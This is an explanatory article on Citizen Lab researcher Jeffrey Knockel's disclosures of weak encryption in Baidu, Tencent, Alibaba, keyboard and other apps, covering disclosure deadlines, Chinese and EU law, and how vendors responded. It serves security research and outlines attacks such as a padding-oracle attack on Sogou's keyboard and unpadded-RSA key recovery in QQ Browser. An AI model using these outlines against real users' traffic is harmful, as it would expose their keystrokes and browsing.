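# Jeffrey Knockel's vulnerability disclosures and how companies responded

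## How does Jeffrey Knockel report what he finds, and what must a company do about it?

Jeffrey Knockel is a computer scientist who reverse-engineers widely used software to find weak encryption and hidden censorship. He has published most of this work through the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy. With various co-authors, he has examined browsers, messaging apps, keyboard apps and search engines from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba, Microsoft and others. After the researchers told companies what they had found, some fixed every problem, some fixed only part of what was reported or disputed it, and a few never answered.

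Knockel defended his doctoral dissertation at the University of New Mexico in 2017. He was already working at the Citizen Lab on a fellowship as a student, according to his old university page. He stayed on as a senior research associate, a title he still used on his own website in 2025. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at Bowdoin College and remains at the Citizen Lab as a research fellow, according to each institution's *Jeffrey Knockel* page.

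Knockel's student page drew a distinction that runs through all his later work. Some software harms its users on purpose, for instance by blocking what they write about sensitive topics, and some harms them by accident, for instance by encrypting their personal data so badly that a stranger can read it. Evidence of accidental exposure is usually a security finding, meaning evidence that a product exposes users' data or devices to third parties. A censorship finding is evidence that a product blocks or alters content for political or similar reasons, usually without telling the user. A company that receives a security finding can thank the researcher and ship an update. Censorship is harder to admit because someone at the company usually intended it.

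### Auditing an app from the outside

An outside audit is a technical examination of a product by people its maker has not hired. It is possible because anyone who installs an app has a copy of the company's code. The researcher can decompile that copy, using a program to turn machine instructions back into something close to readable source code, and then look for the places where the app encrypts or filters something. Next, the researcher runs the app on a test phone with a tool that records the data passing through those places. If the researcher types a known sentence, the tool can show the app passing that sentence and a key to its encryption code. Finally, the researcher captures the traffic as it leaves the phone and works out whether anyone else on the network could recover the sentence.

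Much of this work is now automated. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022) introduced *ThirdEye*, a tool that hooks into running Android apps, logs their encryption keys and settings, and gets around developers' defences against this kind of inspection. Of 12,598 apps, 2,887 (about 23%) used custom encryption for network traffic or files in the phone's shared storage.

Those apps could have used TLS, the standard protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. Web traffic protected by TLS is called HTTPS. Specialists have spent decades publicly testing TLS and fixing the flaws they found. Home-made encryption, which a company designs itself, has usually had no such testing. *ThirdEye* found apps with fixed keys, which are the same for every user, so anyone who extracts an app's key can decrypt all its users' data. It also found apps using old ciphers, such as RC4 and DES, that cryptographers broke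 long ago.

The flaws help network eavesdroppers, meaning anyone who can read traffic between a device and a server, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, an internet provider or a government with access to either. A passive eavesdropper only listens, while an active one also sends messages, such as altered copies of a captured request, and learns from the server's replies. *Protecting the Network Traffic of One Billion People*, a 2024 conference talk by Knockel, Wang and Reichert, described browsers and keyboard apps, each with hundreds of millions of users, whose faulty encryption exposed every site visited and every keystroke to eavesdroppers.

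Decompiling an app sometimes reveals a flaw that captured traffic would never show. When the Citizen Lab (2023) decompiled the iPhone version of Sogou's Chinese keyboard, it found that the app generated encryption keys using a random number generator seeded with the current time, rounded down to a whole second. A 256-bit key should have 2^256 possible values, far too many to try, but this method allowed only one possible key per second. An eavesdropper who knew only the hour a message was sent would have had 3,600 keys to test, and one who had recorded the second would have had one. The app also encrypted all this traffic with HTTPS, so nobody could exploit the flaw in that version. The researchers reported it anyway because older versions might have lacked HTTPS and other apps might share the code.

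Researchers cannot inspect the company's servers. In the same audit, they found that Sogou's Android version transmitted a list of every app on the phone, and they wrote that they did not know what feature this served. They could prove that the list left the phone and that an eavesdropper could read it, but only Sogou could say whether it stored the list, for how long, and who could look at it. Censorship on a server poses a similar problem, so researchers have to experiment by sending messages, seeing which ones fail to arrive, and narrowing down the cause. In 2019, Knockel and Ruohan Xiong published a method for finding which combination of keywords had triggered a filter. Such experiments give good evidence of what a filter does but only indirect evidence of who ordered it or why. When researchers retest an updated product to see whether a flaw is gone, they still cannot see what happens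 on the company's servers.

### The letter and its deadlines

The Citizen Lab practises coordinated disclosure for security findings, which means it tells the company privately about the flaw and gives it a set time to fix it before publishing. The lab's 2023 letter to Sogou, for example, spells out terms that its public policy leaves vague. The lab included a technical description of the flaws and asked what Sogou would do and by when. It also recommended that Sogou send everything over an up-to-date implementation of TLS and stop transmitting data that the keyboard did not need.

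Suppose such a letter goes out on 1 June. The company has 15 calendar days, until 16 June, to send a substantive reply, and an automatic acknowledgement does not count. If it misses that deadline, the Citizen Lab publishes. If it replies in time, it has 45 days from the date of the letter to fix the flaw, so a company that waits until 15 June to answer has 31 days left. The Citizen Lab publishes the details after 16 July, whether or not the company has fully fixed the flaw.

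The researchers may publish sooner if the company has disclosed the flaw, released a fix, or denied that the flaw exists, or if the Citizen Lab sees attackers using it. In the first two cases, secrecy no longer protects much. When attackers already know about the flaw, silence mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. The provision about denial gives the researchers the most leverage in a negotiation, because a company that disputes the finding can lose whatever remains of its 45 days.

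The Citizen Lab also told Sogou in the letter that it might publish all communications about the disclosure. People can now compare how companies behaved largely because of this practice. But because the public may read their messages, some security staff may write less candidly.

Citizen Lab's current *Security Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is looser than the letter. It gives "responsive parties" the same 45 days from first notice, but sets no 15-day limit for companies that never respond and has no clause about publishing correspondence. It lists the four grounds as examples of when the group may shorten or extend the timetable. Citizen Lab's *Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities* already had the same terms in 2020, and the letters added the stricter ones. In practice, the group has given some companies longer than 45 days.

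Forty-five days is on the short side of normal for the field. CERT/CC, a long-established US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, uses the same figure in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and also publishes whether or not a fix exists. Its guidance for others, *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, puts the usual range at 45 to 90 days and advises both sides to treat the number as a starting point for negotiation.

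The argument against any fixed deadline is that publishing an unrepaired flaw teaches attackers about it while users are still exposed. But if a company can postpone publication by not finishing the repair, it has a reason not to finish. The deadline is the only pressure an outside researcher has. The letter does not bind the company, and ignoring it breaks no agreement with the Citizen Lab.

### Duties under Chinese and European law

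Chinese law puts duties on a company that learns of a flaw in its network products. Three government bodies issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), a company must keep a channel open for reports, verify a suspected flaw immediately, and repair it "in a timely manner". It must also warn users if they need to do something themselves, and report the flaw within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A company that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a firm of Tencent's size. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still treats two-day reporting as current law.

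For a Chinese company, the letter of 1 June therefore also starts a second deadline, for reporting the flaw to the ministry. The ministry should know of the flaw by about 3 June, but the public will not hear about it until mid-July, up to 43 days later. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) studied where such reports go next in *Sleight of hand*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They traced a route from the ministry to the national emergency response centre, and from there to partner organisations that include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Their evidence that the office has access is strong, but the evidence that the rules have contributed to attacks is weaker. Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups used more previously unknown flaws in 2022 and thought the rules a "likely" cause, but Cary and Del Rosso concede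 that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

This complicates coordinated disclosure. Many of Knockel's findings concern flaws that let whoever controls a network read its users' traffic, and telling the company privately may mean telling a state that controls networks. Not telling the company seems clearly worse, because it would leave the flaw in place for everyone. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programmes that pay for vulnerability reports, raised a broader worry in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. She said that if other governments copied the two-day rule, each would build up a store of unrepaired flaws worth stealing.

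The same rules restrict researchers. They may not publish a flaw before the company has acted on it, unless they assess it jointly with the company and report to two ministries. They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools for exploiting the flaw. They also may not pass unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's maker. The Citizen Lab publishes on day 45 whether or not the flaw has been fixed, which would break the rule on early publication if its researchers worked in China. A Chinese researcher would also break the rules by privately sending the Citizen Lab, in Toronto, details of an unpublished flaw in a Chinese app. Audits like Knockel's are therefore much easier to do from abroad.

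The European Union's reporting rule is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident. Companies report through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act covers mobile apps and older software still available on the EU market, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so it would cover a Chinese keyboard app on sale in Europe.

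A letter from the Citizen Lab would seldom trigger this duty. Under the Irish guidance, a flaw counts as actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it, and TechTarget notes that flaws patched before exploitation are not covered. Proof that strangers could read a keyboard's traffic is not evidence that anyone did. Passive eavesdropping leaves no trace on the phone or the server, so that evidence may never turn up even if someone was spying. The reporting deadlines don't force a quick repair either, because the 14 days start only once a fix exists. The Act's technical rules for products apply from December 2027.

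### AI models

Neither set of rules helps much with a finding about how an AI model behaves. No attacker is exploiting anything when a chatbot leaves a political subject out of its answers, or when a search engine or messaging app censors content. Researchers also can't decompile a model that runs only on its developer's servers. They have to question it through an account, which the developer can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service discouraged even good-faith testing, and that some researchers feared suspension or legal action.

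*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, including software security specialists, proposed borrowing from the practice described above to handle AI flaws. It called for standard report forms, rules of conduct for testers, and disclosure programmes in which developers accept more than security bugs and promise not to pursue researchers who follow the rules. Because one flaw may affect several developers' models, it also called for a way to pass a report to every company concerned. The proposal does not oblige developers to repair the flaws that testers find.

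An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that it is the first state law to do so. This requirement does not give uninvited researchers a right to conduct audits, and Knockel's audits have all been uninvited.

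## Did browser, meeting and messaging companies fix the flaws reported to them?

Between November 2015 and April 2016, Knockel and his co-authors reported flaws in the web browsers of China's three largest internet companies, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Each company replied within two weeks and released new versions before the Citizen Lab published its findings. The researchers retested those versions and found that every company had left some of the reported flaws unfixed. Later cases ranged from Zoom, which replaced its encryption within two months, to the social network RedNote, which had not answered when the findings came out.

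### Baidu Browser

Citizen Lab's *Baidu's and Don'ts* (2016), by Knockel, Sarah McKune and Adam Senft, examined Baidu's browser, which about 29% of Chinese users had in 2015. Each time the Android version started, it sent Baidu the phone's GPS coordinates unencrypted. It also sent whatever the user typed into the address bar and the full address of every page viewed. HTTPS did not protect these page addresses, because the browser sent them to Baidu separately without encryption.

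The browser encrypted some data, including the phone's IMEI (a permanent serial number) and a list of nearby wireless networks. But it used a fixed key that Baidu built into the app, so an eavesdropper who extracted the key could read this data too. The Windows version, which used a home-made cipher with another built-in key, sent the address and title of each page along with the hard drive's serial number, so an eavesdropper could assemble a particular computer's browsing history.

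A more serious flaw was that Baidu Browser did not check its updates for a digital signature, which lets a program verify that an update comes from its maker. An active eavesdropper could therefore answer the browser's update request with a different program. The researchers tried this with a harmless program that displayed a greeting, and the Windows version downloaded and ran it without asking the user. On Android the user had to approve the installation, but an attacker could have given the fake app Baidu Browser's name and logo.

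The researchers notified Baidu on 26 November 2015. A week later Baidu confirmed all the flaws and said repairs would take at least three weeks. On 6 January it promised a new Android version for 10 January and a Windows version for 24 January, but said it would keep sending search terms unencrypted. Its engineers then found the same flaws in other Baidu products and asked for more time. The researchers agreed to wait until 14 February, 80 days after the first notice.

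The new Android version sent its startup data and page reports over TLS and checked for updates over HTTPS. It still sent address-bar text unencrypted, together with an IMEI that anyone could decrypt. On Windows, Baidu had fixed only one of the four problems, by making the browser check that Baidu had signed each update. The browser still used the weak cipher, and one change had made things worse, because every request to one of Baidu's servers now carried the hard drive's serial number and the computer's network hardware address unencrypted. In *Down on the Baidu*, the Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, described the company's security engineers as very responsive for the most part, so the remaining flaws don't seem to be due to indifference.

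Baidu was less forthcoming about why it collected the data. The Citizen Lab sent it questions on 16 February, and Baidu replied on 22 February, the day before publication. According to CIO's *Baidu web browsers leaked sensitive information, researchers say*, it promised that by the end of that month it would encrypt everything the Android browser sent, and by early May everything the Windows browser sent. It did not answer a question about which user data Chinese law required it to keep, and said it could not comment on why the browser routed requests for certain foreign websites through Baidu's servers, which let users in China open some sites the state normally blocked. SecurityWeek's *Baidu Browser Collects Mounds of User, Device Data* found that few of the questions received a clear answer.

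Baidu told Reuters that its interest in the data was commercial and that it shared some of it with third parties (*Thousands of apps running Baidu code collect, leak personal data*, The Star, 2016). It said it gave law enforcement agencies only the data they lawfully requested, and declined to say who else might have access. Encrypting the data would stop others on the network from reading it, but Baidu would still have all of it.

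Much of the Android leak came from Baidu's analytics kit, ready-made code that developers put in their apps to count users and track what they do. Lookout, a mobile security company, searched its database for the kit and found it in apps with 22,548 distinct names. That overstates the number of real apps because many of the names looked machine-generated. Of the apps, 454 were in the Google Play Store and 6,672 were in one popular Chinese store. The most popular, ES File Explorer, had at least 100 million installs from Google Play alone.

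Baidu said it had notified outside developers who used vulnerable versions of the kit, according to IBTimes UK's *Baidu browser found leaking sensitive user data including GPS coordinates*. Each developer then had to adopt the new kit, and each user had to install the updated app. The Citizen Lab retested only the browser. Nine years later, Rodriguez, Gyatso and colleagues found in *Revisiting BAT Browsers* (2025) that the kit still encrypted some fields with the same built-in key, but now sent them inside TLS, so an eavesdropper could no longer read them.

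### UC Browser and the Five Eyes

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden prompted the Citizen Lab to audit Alibaba's UC Browser in 2015. They showed that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had used data exposed by the browser to spy on people. UC Browser had 400 million monthly users at the end of that year. The Citizen Lab's report does not list Knockel as an author. Alibaba said in 2015 that it had no evidence that anyone had taken user data and that it had asked users to update. The Star later reported that Alibaba had fixed the flaws, but the Citizen Lab's retest before it published in May 2015 had found that some remained.

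Knockel, Senft and Deibert examined UC Browser again in Citizen Lab's *A Tough Nut to Crack* (2016). One leaked slide showed a search tool for the browser's traffic in XKEYSCORE, the US National Security Agency's database of intercepted communications. The tool collected users' IMEI numbers, SIM card numbers, phone models and email addresses. The slide also showed that one target was running version 7.9.3.103, from 2011, so the researchers downloaded that version and analyzed it.

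The browser leaked the same phone and SIM numbers. It also fetched pages, including HTTPS pages, through UC's own servers, which returned the full text to the phone unencrypted. It did not check the signatures of updates, which matched another slide about sending malware to users' phones. From these matches, the researchers concluded that they had most likely found the flaws the agencies used. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, because the slides don't name the flaws.

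The comparison also showed that the first round of repairs had achieved little. Both leaks reported in 2015 appeared to have entered the browser after the 2011 version, so they were probably not the ones on the slides. At least three of the older leaks were still in the browser in 2016. Alibaba had known for a year that intelligence agencies were exploiting its browser, yet it seems not to have looked for similar flaws beyond those the researchers had reported.

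The second disclosure went better. The researchers notified Alibaba on 13 April 2016 and spoke to its engineers by phone the next day. On 17 May Alibaba sent them new Android versions that protected most of the data with TLS. But for search terms and update checks, Alibaba had replaced one easily decrypted cipher with another just as weak, and the browser still sent the IMEI to one server over plain HTTP. New versions on 24 May stopped the IMEI leak but kept the weak cipher for searches and updates. Alibaba said it would move that traffic to HTTPS at a later date. On 3 June the researchers confirmed that Alibaba had fixed all the problems in the Windows version.

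On 3 June the Citizen Lab also sent Alibaba a letter with eleven questions. It asked when the Android search and update traffic would move to HTTPS, and whether Alibaba's payment and shopping apps, which contained the same encryption file, leaked data too. A representative replied on 8 June that the company had fixed the reported problems by the end of May and that the Citizen Lab had confirmed the Android repairs as sufficient. The retest contradicts this. The representative gave no date for the move to HTTPS, and said that UCWeb, the Alibaba subsidiary that made the browser, operated independently and could not speak for other Alibaba products, although the Citizen Lab had addressed its letter to Alibaba.

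The representative added that "we do not believe that consumer personal information has been placed at risk". That claim is hard to reconcile with a screenshot showing users' data in an NSA search tool.

Even after the repairs, Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 that UC Browser sent the domain and title of each page over unencrypted HTTP. Even in private browsing mode, it sent other data encrypted with built-in keys, one of which was "1234567890abcdef".

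### QQ Browser

Tencent's QQ Browser started from a sounder design, at least on Android. It made a new key for each request and encrypted that key with RSA, a system in which the app encrypts data with a public key and only the company's private key can decrypt it. RSA is secure only if the public key contains a number too large to split into its two prime factors. Citizen Lab's *WUP! There It Is* (2016), by Knockel, Senft and Deibert, found that Tencent's number was 128 bits long, when the usual advice was at least 2,048. The researchers typed it into Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, and had the factors in less than a second. They could then decrypt the address of every page a user visited.

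The Windows version used a built-in key, as Baidu's did. It checked that Tencent had signed each update, but it accepted any program Tencent had ever signed. The researchers gave it an old Tencent installer that did not check for Tencent's signature and used that to install their own program.

They reported all this on 5 February 2016 through Tencent's vulnerability site. Tencent confirmed the report on 16 February and released a new Android version on 2 March. The next day it asked for an address where it could send a gift, and by 14 March it had also released a new Windows version. This was the fastest response of the three.

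On Android, Tencent had lengthened the RSA number to 1,024 bits, too long to factor easily, but the browser still sent address-bar text unencrypted. On Windows, it had moved update checks to HTTPS, which stopped the researchers' attacks. The browser now reported only the domain of each page, but it still sent hardware serial numbers under the weak cipher. When the researchers pointed this out, Tencent replied that it had tried its best to resolve everything. It said it used the hard drive's serial number to recognise individual users and offer them "personalized service". By 28 March, when the report came out, Tencent had not answered a letter of 17 March asking why it collected so much data.

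Another weakness remained after QQ Browser adopted a longer RSA key. Software should add random padding to a message before encrypting it with RSA, but QQ Browser added none. *When Textbook RSA is Used to Protect the Privacy* (Knockel, Ristenpart and Crandall, 2018) examined how an attacker with a state's resources could exploit this.

Suppose the browser picks a 128-bit key *k* and sends *c* = *k*^*e* mod *n*, where *e* and *n* make up the public key. An attacker who has captured *c* can multiply it by 2^(127*e*), and Tencent's server will decrypt the result as 2^127 × *k*, which is *k* shifted 127 binary places to the left. The server keeps only the lowest 128 bits, which are the last bit of *k* followed by 127 zeros. That leaves two possible keys. The attacker encrypts a request with one of them and learns the bit from whether the server answers normally. Shifting *k* by 126 places reveals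 the next bit, and after 128 rounds the attacker has the whole key and can read the captured request. A longer RSA key doesn't help, because the attack doesn't require factoring *n*.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that QQ Browser still used RSA without padding in 2025 and sent GPS coordinates unencrypted. They credited the Citizen Lab's disclosures with considerably improving Tencent's protocol but judged that it still fell short of good practice. They also estimated that 14% of apps in one Chinese app store probably used the same protocol.

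### Zoom, MY2022, WeChat and RedNote

Companies outside China also designed their own encryption. In April 2020, soon after the pandemic moved much office work onto Zoom, Bill Marczak and John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab examined the American company's meeting encryption in a report that Knockel did not co-write. Zoom promised 256-bit encryption in its documentation, but everyone in a meeting shared a single 128-bit key, and Zoom used it in a mode that leaves patterns in the data visible. Servers in China sometimes supplied the key even when nobody in the meeting was in China.

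Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, replied the same day. He acknowledged that Zoom could do better with its encryption and said that, while rushing to add capacity in February, it had mistakenly allowed some meetings outside China to connect through Chinese data centres. Zoom stopped this and moved all meetings to stronger 256-bit encryption by the end of May. It also fixed a separate flaw in its virtual waiting rooms within a week, and Marczak and Scott-Railton withheld the details until the flaw was fixed. Zoom probably acted quickly largely because it had millions of new customers who could leave and reporters were writing about its security every day.

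The organisers of the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics faced less of that pressure because attendees had little choice about using their systems. Visitors could use the official app, MY2022, to submit health and travel information. Knockel found that the app failed to check the certificates of some servers, so an attacker intercepting the connection could pose as one of those servers and collect what the user sent. He notified the Beijing organising committee on 3 December 2021 and had received no reply when he published on 18 January 2022. A newly released iPhone version still had the flaw. The International Olympic Committee responded that two cybersecurity testing organisations had found no critical vulnerabilities in the app. Outsiders could not easily check this claim, though anyone with the app and a test server could repeat Knockel's experiment.

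Citizen Lab's *Should We Chat, Too?* (2024) reported a more reassuring result for MMTLS, Tencent's modified version of TLS, which protects most of the traffic of the messaging app WeChat. The researchers tested two Android versions from 2022 using an account with an American phone number, and warned that the app behaves differently for people with mainland Chinese numbers. They found no way to break the encryption completely, but Tencent's changes had weakened some of the protections in standard TLS. An older, home-made encryption layer beneath MMTLS had more serious flaws, though MMTLS shielded it from eavesdroppers. Tencent replied that it was already moving the older layer to a better encryption method.

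RedNote, a Chinese social network, gained many American users in January 2025, when TikTok faced a ban in the United States. Its app fetched images and videos without encryption, so an eavesdropper could see what people were viewing. Other flaws came from code supplied by two outside companies, NEXTDATA and MobTech. The Citizen Lab wrote to NEXTDATA on 13 November 2024 and to MobTech on 26 November. When neither replied, it wrote to RedNote on 16 January 2025. None of the three had answered by 12 February, 27 days after the letter to RedNote and well past the Citizen Lab's limit for a first reply. The researchers published after confirming that a newer version of the app had the same problems.

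### WireWatch

All of these audits examined one app at a time. Citizen Lab's *WireWatch* (2025), by Mona Wang, Knockel and Zoë Reichert with Prateek Mittal and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton, measured how common the problem was. The researchers built a system that automatically detected non-standard encryption in apps' network traffic. They ran it on 1,699 popular Android apps, 882 from the Google Play Store and 817 from the Mi Store, phone maker Xiaomi's app store for users in mainland China.

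In the Mi Store, 47.6% of the apps sent data under home-made encryption without TLS, compared with 3.5% in Google's store. The share was 67.2% among apps with more than a billion downloads, according to CyberInsider, a security news site, and 40.8% among those with fewer than 50 million.

Home-made encryption is not always breakable, so the researchers manually analyzed the 18 most popular protocols, which belonged to nine families. Uren (2025), in *Chinese Mobile App Encryption is Suspiciously Awful*, reports that eight of the nine had flaws that let eavesdroppers decrypt traffic. *The widespread popularity of insecure proprietary network encryption in the Android ecosystem* (2026), a conference talk on the same work, counts seven that a passive eavesdropper could decrypt. The two figures are compatible if the eighth required an active attack. As in the browsers, the flaws were built-in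 keys, guessable keys, and RSA without proper padding. They affected 26.9% of the Mi Store apps, or about 220, which together had 130 billion downloads.

It is still unclear why so many Chinese companies made the same mistakes. Uren suspected that the government might welcome them, and asked whether some unknown directive encouraged them. Citizen Lab had considered the same possibility in 2016, after finding that Baidu and Tencent used an identical non-standard cipher, which was very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it had no explicit evidence of an order. Lax industry habits could also have led to these mistakes. Andy Tian, who ran an app company in Beijing, told Reuters in 2016 that weak encryption was "a growing pain" of a fast-growing industry. Many of the flaws came from shared code, which favours this explanation, because a developer who adds a flawed software kit to an app copies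 its mistakes without being ordered to. That doesn't explain why the kit's maker avoided TLS.

The researchers began notifying companies in November 2024 and gave them until April 2025, much longer than the usual 45 days. CyberInsider reported that Tencent, MobTech and the video companies iQIYI and Kuaishou acknowledged the problems and began issuing patches. MobTech had therefore answered after the RedNote report came out. Alibaba, which had taken the researchers' calls within a day in 2016, did not respond by the deadline. Neither did Shumei, known in English as NEXTDATA, whose kit had a flaw that let attackers learn the contents of files on a user's phone.

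The researchers estimated that the fixes that followed improved security for up to a billion people. But they had also found hundreds of other home-made protocols in popular apps, and considered it infeasible to analyze each one and report its flaws by hand.

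## What did keyboard makers do when told that keystrokes were exposed?

A flaw in a keyboard app can expose everything people write, including passwords and messages that another app would have encrypted. Most people in mainland China type the sound of a word in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, and then choose from a list of matching characters. Hundreds of characters can share a sound, so many keyboard apps, called cloud-based keyboards, send what the user types to a server, which suggests the intended characters.

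Tencent's Sogou was the most popular of these keyboards in 2023, with over 450 million monthly users. In Citizen Lab's *Please Do Not Make It Public* (2023), Knockel, Zoë Reichert and Mona Wang showed that an active eavesdropper could read what people typed with its Windows and Android versions.

### Sogou's error codes

Sogou protected this traffic with a home-made system called EncryptWall. It used AES, a sound and standard cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. A message rarely fills its last block exactly, so the app filled the gap with padding bytes, each set to the number of bytes added. A two-byte gap, for example, got two bytes with the value 2. After decrypting a request, Sogou's server returned error code 400 if the padding was wrong, and 500 if the padding was right but the decrypted text was not a valid web address.

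That difference was enough to recover the text without the key. In the mode Sogou used, the server decrypts each block and then combines it with the previous encrypted block by XOR, an operation that flips chosen bits and undoes itself when repeated. Changing a byte of the previous encrypted block therefore predictably changes the matching byte of the decrypted text.

An eavesdropper who captures a message can recover the last byte of a block, *p*, by changing the matching byte of the previous encrypted block, *c*. The eavesdropper sends the server copies of the message with different values in place of *c*, and within 256 tries the server returns a code other than 400 for one value, *c′*. The padding must then be valid, which almost always means that the altered text ends in 1. So *p* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *c′* = 1, and the eavesdropper can solve for *p*. The eavesdropper then makes the last byte decrypt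 to 2 and searches for the byte before it in the same way. A whole block takes at most 4,096 messages. The error codes applied only to the web address field, but Sogou encrypted the typed text with the same key, so an eavesdropper could submit the encrypted text in the address field and decrypt it too.

Cryptographers had known of this attack since 2002, and developers had protected TLS against it by 2003. The EFF, an American digital rights group where Wang used to work, repeated the standard advice that developers should use well-vetted encryption libraries, because even fairly careful home-made encryption can leak information through a side channel like this one.

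### "Please do not make it public"

The researchers emailed Tencent on 31 May 2023, got no reply, and reported the flaw again through the company's security website on 16 June. On 25 June Tencent dismissed the flaw as little or no risk and said it looked forward to "your next more exciting report". Eighteen hours later it wrote that this reply had been wrong and that it was working on the problem, and added "please do not make it public". The Citizen Lab could have published at once because Tencent's first answer denied the flaw, but the researchers gave the company until 31 July, 45 days after the second report.

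On 28 June Tencent said it had emailed a repair plan, but the email never arrived. The researchers found that China's national firewall was injecting false answers to lookups of the Citizen Lab's domain, including those for where to deliver its mail. At Tencent's request they emailed the company on 4 July, and the plan arrived the same day at a University of Toronto address. They couldn't be certain that the firewall had caused the problem, but a message of 27 July, which Tencent sent to both addresses, supported the theory. The Citizen Lab's copy arrived a day late after stalling on its way out of Tencent's mail server.

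The block probably did little harm, because Tencent had already begun repairs and could still reply through its security website. Without that website, Tencent would have seemed to have stopped replying. The researchers decided to send later disclosures from a domain that China does not block.

Tencent's first fix, on 30 June, made its servers return code 400 for every error. An altered web address almost never decrypts to a valid one, so an attacker targeting the Windows app now saw 400 whether the padding was right or wrong. The Android app also sent some data in additional fields, and the attack still worked on those because correct padding produced the success code 200.

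Tencent then said which app versions would complete the fix. The researchers retested them on 18 July and found no remaining problems in the Windows and iPhone versions, but Android version 11.25 still sent some of the vulnerable requests without HTTPS. They told Tencent, which released version 11.26 two days later, and that version passed. Without the retest, the researchers would have told Android users to install an update that still had the flaw. Tencent completed the fix 50 days after the first email and 11 days before the deadline.

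### Nine vendors

The Sogou findings prompted Knockel, Wang and Reichert to test cloud-based keyboards from nine vendors for Citizen Lab's *The Not-So-Silent Type* (2024). Three of the vendors, Tencent, Baidu and iFlytek, develop keyboard apps. The other six, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, Vivo and Honor, make phones and preinstall their own keyboards, customised versions of the developers' apps, or both. The researchers used devices made for the Chinese market and typed phrases such as "nihaocanyoureadthis" to see whether they could recover the text from the network traffic.

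The researchers could read keystrokes from the apps of eight of the nine vendors, all except Huawei. For six of the eight, a passive eavesdropper could read keystrokes from at least one app, while attacks on Tencent's and Vivo's apps required an active eavesdropper. The researchers estimated from market figures that these flaws and those in Sogou affected up to a billion people.

In the table, "weak" means that the app's encryption fell short of TLS but the researchers could not fully decrypt the typed text.

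| Vendor | Flaw | Reply to the researchers | Status on 1 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (QQ Pinyin) | Same flaw as Sogou | After 13 days; asked for time until the end of March | Still exploitable |
| Baidu | Fixed key on Windows; weak encryption on Android and iPhone | None before publication | Weak on all three |
| iFlytek | Key on Android based on the time of day | After the third email | Fixed |
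| Samsung | No encryption in its own keyboard; fixed key in Baidu's | Same day | Own keyboard fixed; Baidu's weak |
| Xiaomi | Exploitable Sogou, Baidu and iFlytek keyboards | None | Sogou and iFlytek fixed; Baidu's weak |
| OPPO | Exploitable Sogou and Baidu keyboards | Next day; promised updates by the end of March | Sogou fixed; Baidu's weak |
| Vivo | Exploitable Sogou keyboard | None | Fixed |
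| Honor | Fixed key in its default keyboard, made by Baidu | Next day; later referred the researchers to Baidu | Still exploitable |
| Huawei | None found | No flaw to answer | No known flaw |

Anyone who stored the traffic could still use a passive attack to read what people typed before they installed an update. The researchers had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, but they noted that the Five Eyes agencies had exploited similar ones in UC Browser.

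iFlytek's Android app encrypted each request with the long-broken cipher DES. It made the key by combining the current time in seconds with a fixed number, and then sent the time unencrypted in the same request. Anyone who had worked out the formula could calculate the key for every message.

The Citizen Lab wrote to iFlytek in English on 8 and 25 September 2023 and got no answer. On 3 November it wrote again, with a subject line and a one-sentence summary in Chinese. iFlytek fixed the flaw the next day and replied on 6 November, apologising for the delay. It explained that a misconfigured server had let the app use HTTP instead of HTTPS, and that the company had chosen DES as a compromise between speed and security. Because the fix was on the server, users did not have to install anything.

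The researchers suspected that a language barrier had caused the silence, and they advise others to include at least a subject line and a short summary in the company's language. This is sensible and takes little effort, but there is little evidence that it works. Samsung answered an English notice on the day it arrived, while Baidu, Vivo and Xiaomi did not answer notices with Chinese subject lines. In the published correspondence, the Chinese part of the subject line to Xiaomi names Vivo, a competitor. This may be a copying mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers sent it that way, it may have made a reply less likely.

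Samsung's own keyboard had the simplest flaw. On Chinese-market devices, it sent text typed in pinyin to Sogou's servers without encryption. The Citizen Lab reported this on 16 October 2023. Samsung obtained a patch from Sogou and began releasing updates on 21 November, and the researchers had confirmed the fix by 12 December.

The researchers then told Samsung about the Baidu keyboard on the same tablet. Samsung helped get a newer version onto the tablet, but that version still had weak encryption. On 6 February 2024, Samsung wrote that the weakness was common to Baidu's apps and that naming Samsung might mislead readers into thinking its devices were riskier than others. That concern was reasonable because Baidu had written the code, but Samsung had chosen to ship the app, and the researchers listed its device alongside those of the other phone makers.

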